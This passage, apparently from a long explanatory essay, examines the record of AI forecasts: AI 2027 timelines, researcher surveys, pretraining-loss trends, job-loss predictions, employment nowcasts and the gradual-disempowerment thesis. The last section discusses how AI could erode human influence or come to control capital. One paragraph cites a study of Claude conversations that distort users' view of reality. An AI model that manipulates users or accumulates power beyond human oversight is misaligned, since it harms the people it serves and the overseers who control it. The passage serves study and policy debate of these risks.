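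In the scenario's main event, AI overtakes people during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The average of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category. They also found that a published graph of task lengths contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph and 104% of the pace their model implied. Forecasters who grade themselves face many such choices, even if they are unbiased.

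A good record for 2025 is also limited evidence about 2027, because the early part of the scenario mostly continues trends that other forecasters could see, such as better coding agents and higher revenue. Its distinctive claim is that progress will become much faster once AI does most AI research. As with *The Limits to Growth*, data from the years before the predicted turning point are little help in judging whether it will come.

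In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided some evidence on that claim. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows its development.

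In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and he has now moved it back. Good forecasters change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but anyone who planned around each date would have changed plans twice in about a year.

### Asking the experts for a date

Large surveys of AI researchers are no steadier. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median answer moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047.

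A change of that size may reflect only a moderate change of mind. Suppose a researcher's probability that human-level AI will exist by a given year rises by one percentage point per year around the middle of the century. If the researcher then raises the probability for every year by 13 points, the year in which it reaches 50% comes 13 years earlier. The researchers also had a good reason to become more confident, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

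The effect of wording on the forecasts is harder to justify. The survey also asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, and the 2023 date is 69 years later than that year's answer about tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time businesses need to adopt a technology. But in both questions, researchers were told to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same.

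This suggests that most researchers don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Thinking about a whole occupation, such as surgeon, may bring more obstacles to mind than thinking about tasks. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A planner can't treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years, but the survey is still good evidence that researchers disagree widely and that many became more confident during 2023.

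An older study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI. Many placed it 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Recent forecasts don't fit that pattern. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus for a somewhat easier version of human-level AI was about 2070, or 50 years away. By early 2026 it was about 2033, or seven years away.

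### When a trend breaks

Extrapolating a trend avoids the problem of wording, provided that the trend continues. One of the basic measures of a language model is its pretraining loss, which describes how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next).

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word (strictly, the next piece of a word). If a model gives the right word a probability of 25% every time, its loss is 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At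 the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the old rate.

Nobody who extended the old line in January 2026 would have come close. What a forecaster should do next depends on why the line bent, and there are at least three explanations:

1. AI may be speeding up AI research, in which case the new pace could continue or increase.
2. OpenAI may be catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. The pace should then fall again, perhaps to something like the average for the whole period, which is roughly 0.05 a year.
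3. The bend may be partly a fault of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the sample of code was small.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, companies train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, loss barely changed while the models improved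 greatly. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed this progress, and might now overestimate how much faster capability is growing.

Indexes that combine many tests have also shown breaks in trend. The research group Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with only one such break each. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it adopted the same training methods a year later, not because AI was speeding up AI research. That would weaken the case for moving the forecasts of *AI 2027* to earlier dates again.

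A break also makes the new trend harder to extrapolate, because only the data since the break reflect it. Farmer and Lafond's formula for costs gives an idea of the effect. The expected squared error of a three-year forecast is proportional to 3 + 9/5, or 4.8, with five years of past data, and to 3 + 9/1, or 12, with one. The typical error is almost 60% larger with one year of data, even if the new trend holds.

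Todd's 2025 forecast split the difference between two trends, which is reasonable when nobody knows which will last. The forecast failed, but one case can't show that the faster trend is always the better bet. It would be more useful to state a forecast for each explanation and look for data that distinguish them. For instance, if OpenAI was merely catching up, companies that never stopped improving their pretraining should show no similar bend. Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve, which makes such a comparison possible.

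### Forecasts of lost jobs

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a longer record, and people read the best-known ones as forecasts about jobs when they were about technology. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of those jobs, such as the originality, persuasion or manual dexterity they require, and applied it to 702 occupations.

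Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, and said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear. Many readers missed the distinction. Between the end of 2013 and early 2020, American employers added roughly 15 million jobs. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of being automatable, yet the United States had more of them ten years later.

Frey and Osborne's estimate was fragile even as a claim about technology. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers do and put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%, because most people in "routine" occupations also do some things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had also treated originality as an obstacle to automation, but language models have since become good at many kinds of writing. The two decades they considered end in 2033, so it is too early for a final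 verdict, but there was no sign of mass job losses in the first decade.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places. According to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), Hinton has admitted that his prediction about jobs was wrong.

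AI's ability to read scans was a poor guide to radiologists' employment. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Suppose AI saves them one sixth of their working time. If faster results lead doctors to order 20% more scans, the workload becomes 5/6 × 1.2 = 1 times its original size, and hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Predicting the number of jobs therefore requires forecasting demand for scans as well as AI's abilities.

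Hinton's forecast was also advice, and if medical students had followed it, there would have been a shortage of radiologists whether or not the software worked.

### Which signals are reliable?

Sarma and colleagues rated the signals that people commonly use to judge when human-level AI might arrive:

| Signal | Robustness |
|:--|:--:|
| Growth of computing power used for training | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
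| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium |
| Specific dates | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. Computing power can be counted, for example, but more of it doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Specific dates rate low partly because nobody has a record of predicting human-level AI correctly, and a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

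The bottom of the ranking is sensible, but the top is more doubtful. Investment is supposed to be informative because companies risk their own money. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the companies investing most are often those making the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend because it fears falling behind a rival. Surveys, prediction markets and computer models have all moved towards earlier dates. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they were independent, but the people who produce these forecasts read one another's work and react to the same new AI models.

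### Forecasts that steer money and policy

Forecasts of AI progress also affect that progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which can speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, because they expected AI to become far more capable. That spending paid for some of the progress that then seemed to confirm the forecasts, much as chip makers' plans helped to fulfil Moore's law.

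Forecasts of rapid progress can also turn out wrong because they frighten people into slowing it. OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss data to propose common limits, which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If companies adopted such limits because of a forecast that AI would automate its own research in 2027, and it did so in 2030 instead, the forecast would look wrong even if it would have been right without the limits. Lifland and colleagues allow for this in their forecast by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

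Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Loss would then become a worse guide to capability just as regulators began to rely on it.

### Is the direction enough?

Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress can argue that their forecasts were still useful. They did predict large improvements, so someone who acted on their forecasts would have prepared for the right kind of future, if rather late. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that it matters little to most decision-makers whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2030, and that the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates matters more.

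For some decisions this is right. Suppose a government needs three years to train inspectors for advanced AI, expects to need them at some point between 2029 and 2033, and could start training in 2026 or wait until 2030. If recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, the government has a reason to start early. If that turns out to be wrong, it will pay the inspectors for up to four years before they are needed. Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing on triggers for revising plans, such as AI being able to complete several-week software projects on its own. As with the Thames Barrier, a trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act, and three years of training may be too long if capability doubles every few months.

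The direction of past forecasting errors is a less certain guide than the direction of progress. Correcting for a known bias works only while the bias lasts, and forecasters who predicted too little progress in 2025 may overcorrect. Company leaders, who predicted slightly too much, have presumably not become more cautious.

The direction of errors in forecasts of AI's abilities also does not carry over to forecasts of its effects. A health minister who knew in 2016 that AI would improve faster than most experts expected would still not have known whether to train more radiologists or fewer.

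## AI and jobs: measuring effects as they happen

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs have a poor record, so governments might do better to measure those effects early enough to respond. The most reliable official records can take a year or more to reach researchers, so economists have turned to faster sources, such as payroll data and logs of what people ask chatbots.

### How a nowcast works

Statisticians make a nowcast by tying a fast but partial source to a slower official series. They work out from past months how the two have moved together, for instance

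nowcast of new jobs = a + b × number of new job adverts.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.2, so the estimate from 50,000 new adverts is 10,000 new jobs. If the official count, published weeks later, is only 8,000, the statisticians lower b slightly before making the next estimate. This correction matters because the link between adverts and jobs can change. For example, if AI makes adverts easier to write, employers may post more of them without hiring more people.

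A nowcast is "peeking", since most of what it estimates has already happened, but it can still be wrong. On 2 September 2026, the payroll company ADP reported that American private employers had added 38,000 jobs in August, the fewest since January (Irwin, 2026, *August hiring was tepid as jobs report looms*). Two days later, the official report showed a surge in employment and revised the figures for earlier months (Econbrowser, 2026, *Business Cycle Indicators*).

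### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of a nowcast is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the CDC published its figures. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with the CDC's records and kept the 45 that fitted best. But the records contained only 1,152 data points, so many terms would fit by coincidence. The engineers had to remove some terms that merely followed the seasons, such as searches about high-school basketball.

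Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google changed the formula. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season they were about twice the CDC's figure. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues found that its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's own, slightly old figures. Flu Trends therefore had a skill of about −0.6 against that baseline. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.23 points, so the searches did contain useful information.

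Lazer and colleagues suggested several causes. News about flu can lead healthy people to search for it. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, and both changes probably increased flu searches. Regularly recalibrating the formula would have reduced the errors, since new CDC figures arrived every week and the errors tended to persist from one week to the next. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

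### Five ways to track AI's effect on work

No official series counts jobs lost to AI, so researchers cannot calibrate a nowcast of them. Instead, they look for differences between groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's payroll records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Yale's Budget Lab tracks how fast the mix of American occupations is changing. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work tasks they involve, and the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI.

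| Project | Data | Delay | Comparison | Result |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| US payroll study | Pay records of 3.5 to 5 million workers | About six weeks | People of the same age in less exposed occupations | Young workers 19% behind in June 2026 |
| Danish study | Survey of 25,000 workers, linked to official records | 15 months | Workers and workplaces that had not adopted chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% by the end of 2024 |
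| Yale Budget Lab | Monthly household survey | A few weeks | Earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet | No clear disruption as of October 2025 |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations with Claude | About two months | None | 45% of conversations automated a task in November 2025 |
| Census Bureau | Survey of businesses | A few weeks | Earlier answers | 25% of workplaces used AI in late 2026 |

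Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19.

Exposed occupations had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with other occupations. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study gave 13% for that month because it used a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would therefore exaggerate the gap's growth.

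Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

Some evidence suggests AI is a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that gap to 9 points. Education may be a separate cause, or AI may be good at the kind of work people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, finds that the decline becomes statistically significant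 only in 2024 with the fullest set of adjustments. Earlier declines probably had other causes.

The Danish study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in pay of workers who adopted chatbots − change in pay of those who did not.

If pay rose by 5% for workers who adopted AI and by 4.5% for other workers, the estimated effect of AI on pay would be half a percentage point. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that the effects on both pay and hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release. It does report that employers reorganised tasks and created new ones.

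The Yale tracker adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has changed and halves the total. If clerks fall from 30% to 27% of workers and nurses rise from 10% to 13%, the result is (3 + 3) ÷ 2, or 3 points. The first report, in October 2025, found the mix of occupations changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

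### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement concerns only young workers. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernaes and Kostøl (2026) found almost no difference in employment growth across all ages between the most and least exposed occupations in Norway (0.1% and 0.3% between October 2022 and February 2026). In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) linked AI exposure to lower employment in American data only for younger workers, and inferred that AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly.

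A large gap for young workers is compatible with a small effect on the total. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points in growth, and nobody affected found other work, total employment would be lower by only

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

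The studies also measure different things. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. But a graduate who becomes a waiter after failing to find a programming job widens the payroll gap without raising unemployment. The Yale index may barely change if firms hire fewer young programmers but keep more of the older ones.

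A small survey can also miss a real effect. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and about 8% are unemployed. The margin of error for the change between two summers is about 2.4 percentage points, so a rise of 2 points would usually not be statistically significant.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't gives a misleading estimate of the effect on a whole occupation if adoption also affects the other firms. An accounting firm that uses AI to serve more clients, for example, may take business from rivals without AI, which then cut pay. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with other occupations captures effects on the whole occupation, but it also includes the effects of anything else that hit those occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring.

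Finally, the Danish records end in December 2024, before many of the AI agents that can complete long tasks were released. That end date cannot fully explain why the Danish and American results differ, because the American gap was already visible by then and the Danish researchers found no effect on early-career jobs either. Denmark may be different. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap, which is smaller in national surveys. The sample contains few very small firms and leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

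The last two trackers do not measure employment, so they cannot settle the matter. Anthropic's data show which tasks people give to Claude, but not whether employers then need fewer staff. As with Google Flu Trends, changes to the product can also affect the data. The automated share of conversations fell by about 4 percentage points in late 2025, and Anthropic suggested that new product features might be partly responsible.

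The Census survey covers businesses of all kinds, but it counts a firm where one person drafts emails with AI the same as one that has automated a department. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the latest share, 25%, is not directly comparable with older figures. That share was still 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, which shows that AI is spreading faster than they expected.

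### Layoffs, building sites and the share of pay

American figures from late 2026 illustrate how hard it is to attribute a change in the economy to AI.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The count relies on companies' own explanations for their layoffs. It misses vacancies that they never advertise, which matter most if the payroll study is right about hiring. It may also include ordinary cost-cutting that companies attribute to AI because that sounds better to investors. Another count, reported by Lichtenberg, fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall thirtyfold in five months, so much of the change must reflect companies' decisions and explanations.

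Goldman Sachs also estimated that employment in construction linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its trend since 2022. This is good evidence that AI investment creates demand for builders, but the estimate depends on the assumed trend, and some of these people would otherwise have found other work. Most of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast that the data-centre boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent jobs running the centres. Subtracting 208,000 from 319,000 would therefore not give AI's net effect on employment.

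Estimates of AI's net effect on jobs are small. Goldman Sachs calculated that AI had reduced American job growth by roughly 16,000 a month over a year, without fully counting data-centre hiring. Another estimate by the bank, from June 2026, was a reduction of 11,000 a month in the affected industries. In December, the government lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, so ordinary revisions could easily hide an effect of this size.

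Employees' share of national income is an even less direct guide to AI's effects. A fall shows that other incomes, including profits, have grown faster than pay, but not why. The share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots existed. It can also fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If employees receive $50 of $100 in national income and higher profits at chip makers raise the total to $101, their share drops to 49.5%.

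AI's effect on layoffs may also arrive late. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects another year of little hiring or firing. Low layoff figures before a recession may therefore be no more reassuring than banks' good test results before 2008.

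### Incident reports

Some harms are separate events that people can report. The AI Incident Database has collected public accounts of them since 2020. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Investigators can learn from a single report how a failure happened, without waiting for a statistical pattern.

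Trends in the number of reports are harder to interpret, because

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report.

Incident reports can rise while incidents fall. If incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year while a new law raises the share reported from 10% to 20%, reports rise from 10 to 16. Incident reports also tend to miss structural harm. If 10,000 firms each advertise one fewer junior job, there are fewer openings for junior workers but no incident to report.

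### RAND's case for frequent, varied indicators

Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND review that annual assessments will be too slow if AI changes society within a few years. They recommend following several indicators in real time, including the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, scores on private tests and AI researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. Their triggers for revising plans include AI completing long software projects and evidence that AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure this automation, but each may be reluctant to share its figures while its rivals keep theirs secret.

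Using several indicators can reduce false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators has a 70% chance of detecting a real change and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. If the government acts when at least two of them signal a change, it detects 78% of changes and the chance of a false alarm falls to 2.8%. This works only if the indicators' errors are independent. The Yale tracker and the payroll study, for example, both use the same ratings of which occupations are exposed to AI, so a mistake in those ratings could cause errors in both.

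Checking an indicator more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a government that checks once a year has a 5% chance of getting one that year. If it checks every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A trigger for monthly data therefore needs a higher threshold or several bad readings in a row, which delays the response a little. For jobs, a sensible trigger might be the payroll gap spreading to older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to the age of 34.

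Sarma and colleagues think that policies for workers can be based on measured effects, such as lost jobs, while safety measures should come earlier, based on what AI systems can do. They concede that governments may not have time to observe and adjust if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a more general problem with waiting for evidence. While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. Britain could still have planned its towns around other transport,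 but nobody had much reason to.

Better foresight could in principle ease the dilemma. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents trace the possible consequences of four AI products, one of them only a concept. The agents listed 103 different risks, which were generally wider in scope than those people suggested, but experts' suggestions seemed more likely to happen. The researchers judged the lists by people's ratings, not by later events. Such a list may help a government decide what to measure, but it does not show which risks will occur.

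Collingridge's advice was to keep decisions easy to reverse. For example, a school that uses AI tutors can keep its teachers until it knows how well the pupils are learning. If it dismisses them first, a bad result will be much harder to correct.

### When monitoring can replace prediction

Monitoring can replace a forecast of when harm will occur if

detection delay + response time < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

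The detection delay includes the time a change needs to grow large enough to stand out from normal variation and the time needed to collect and publish the data. The response time covers agreeing on a policy, setting it up and waiting for it to work.

Suppose that a gap in young people's employment becomes detectable at 4 percentage points. At 40 points, so many firms have closed their training programmes that the country cannot rebuild them within a generation. Publishing the data takes two months and an effective response takes three years. These invented figures compare a slow change with a fast one:

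| | Slow change | Fast change |
|:--|:--:|:--:|
| Growth of the gap | 2 points a year | 2 points a month |
| Time to reach 4 points | 24 months | 2 months |
| Publication | 2 months | 2 months |
| Response | 36 months | 36 months |
| Total | 62 months | 40 months |
| Time to reach 40 points | 240 months | 20 months |

Monitoring is enough for the slow change, with almost 15 years to spare. The government could even wait 15 months for records as good as Denmark's. For the fast change, the response comes 20 months too late, and instant data would shorten the delay by only two months. Preparing the policy in advance would help much more. If the government had already passed the law and trained the staff, so that the response took 12 months, the total delay would be 16 months, and the policy would take effect four months before the harm became irreversible.

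The government still has to forecast how fast the gap could plausibly grow and when the damage would become permanent. London's flood-defence planners have the same problem with their signposts, but they can draw on long records of sea level. There are no comparable records of an economy with AI that can do most office work.

The calculation also assumes that the gap grows steadily and visibly. If companies save their layoffs for a recession, as Briggs found, the indicators might barely change for years and then pass both 4 and 40 points within a few months. A government worried about this could ask firms which jobs they would cut in a downturn, as the Bank of England asked financial firms what they would sell in a crisis.

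## Gradual disempowerment: what can be forecast about a structural AI risk

Monitoring is of little use once a change has become irreversible. The thesis of gradual disempowerment predicts that people could slowly and irreversibly lose influence over their society without noticing, even if there is no coup, war or accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version.

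### Why institutions need people

Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
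4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. It also relies on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing and paperwork, the government would have less reason to look after its citizens and less to fear from them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since communities whose beliefs left them unable to feed themselves tended not to last, but an AI economy could keep running whatever people believed.

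These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying, more favorable laws can speed up automation, and people with lower incomes then have less say over markets and politics. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each firm or ministry chooses the faster and cheaper option because its rivals will.

### Can ownership and votes hold without labour?

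*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people can lose their wages and still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Since few people own much capital, the notes predict that power will become concentrated among a few people. They also guess that the disempowerment of everyone by AI that does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

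The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies that human owners would resemble the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution, and they lost their dominance to people who used new kinds of capital better. Owners can fall behind even while their capital grows. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, earn 10% a year on it and spend half of that return. Organisations run by AI own the other 1%, earn the same return and reinvest all of it. People's capital grows by 5% a year and the organisations' by 10%, so the organisations own more than people after about 99 years.

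But this calculation assumes that some capital has no human owner. According to the Alignment Forum notes, there is no reason competition would lead to that, because an owner can let AI manage an investment without oversight and still keep the profits. In *gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one of the paper's authors expected the barrier against AI rights to be the first safeguard to weaken. The decline of the aristocracy is also a doubtful warning, because people generally don't regard it as a bad thing, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on a forum post about the paper.

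Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to lose influence in a similar way. Elections can continue, but their results matter less if the government no longer needs voters' taxes or cooperation. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend entirely on the state, which would need little from them.

Critics find it especially hard to see how presidents and chief executives would lose power. Leaders with honest AI advisers can ask whether a plan will make them lose control, and reject it if so. One of the paper's authors called this a good objection and replied that the outcome depends on how hard it is for leaders to cooperate. If they can easily agree not to race one another, they may be fine. If not, they may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Another participant doubted that leaders have so much freedom even now, since prime ministers and chief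 executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

The objection narrows the thesis. It gives good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power, but weaker reasons to think ordinary citizens would keep it. For most people, losing their influence to a few thousand owners would be almost as bad as losing it to machines.

### Direction, mechanism, threshold and date

The thesis makes several predictions that could fail separately. One is that people's influence will decline as AI replaces their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of popular culture that AI produces and AI's role in making law, among other things. Evidence against this prediction would be a long period in which AI took over much of the work while people's incomes held steady and they still got the policies they wanted. A fall in labour's share alone would not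 settle the matter, because the critics expect that too.

Some indicators that seem relevant to gradual disempowerment measure a different problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the problem had become more common over time. These harms can occur without a loss of political or economic power, as when someone lets a chatbot write a letter to an ex-partner. The study describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem.

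The mechanism is that institutions serve people less when they need people less. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares the future to states that depend on oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for generous public services although citizens have little political power. The comparison therefore suggests that people could lose political power without becoming poor. Even the effect on political power is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions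 can survive such a change.

The mechanism also depends on how strongly the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose leads to a further loss of g units elsewhere, which leads to another g², and so on. If g is below 1, then

total loss = 1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g).

The original loss doubles when g is 0.5 and grows fivefold when g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until it is total.

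Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the forces that would reduce g. People who lose influence may organise, protest or refuse to use the technology. They may also react before the technology arrives, so warnings of disempowerment could help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. The criticism is fair, but resistance has often worked because workers could strike, and they lose that power if AI can do their jobs. Cases in which people lost economic power to AI and then won it back through politics would be evidence against the mechanism.

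The threshold is the point at which the loss becomes permanent. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify its level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It describes influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not specify how to count a society in which a thousand people control everything. Forecasters would have to settle that first, because otherwise the authors and the critics might each claim to have been right about the same society.

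People can test whether a loss is still reversible, although nobody can observe that it is permanent. For example, a welfare ministry could try to pay benefits for a month without AI. Success would be evidence that the country had not passed the threshold in that area. If the ministry failed, that would be a warning, although it might still be able to retrain its staff.

Kulveit and colleagues don't name a year, so there is no date by which their prediction would have failed. A conditional forecast would be more useful, for instance that citizens will lose most of their influence over policy within 20 years of AI doing half of today's paid work. That forecast would fail if 20 years passed after that point without such a loss.

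### A test of the mechanism

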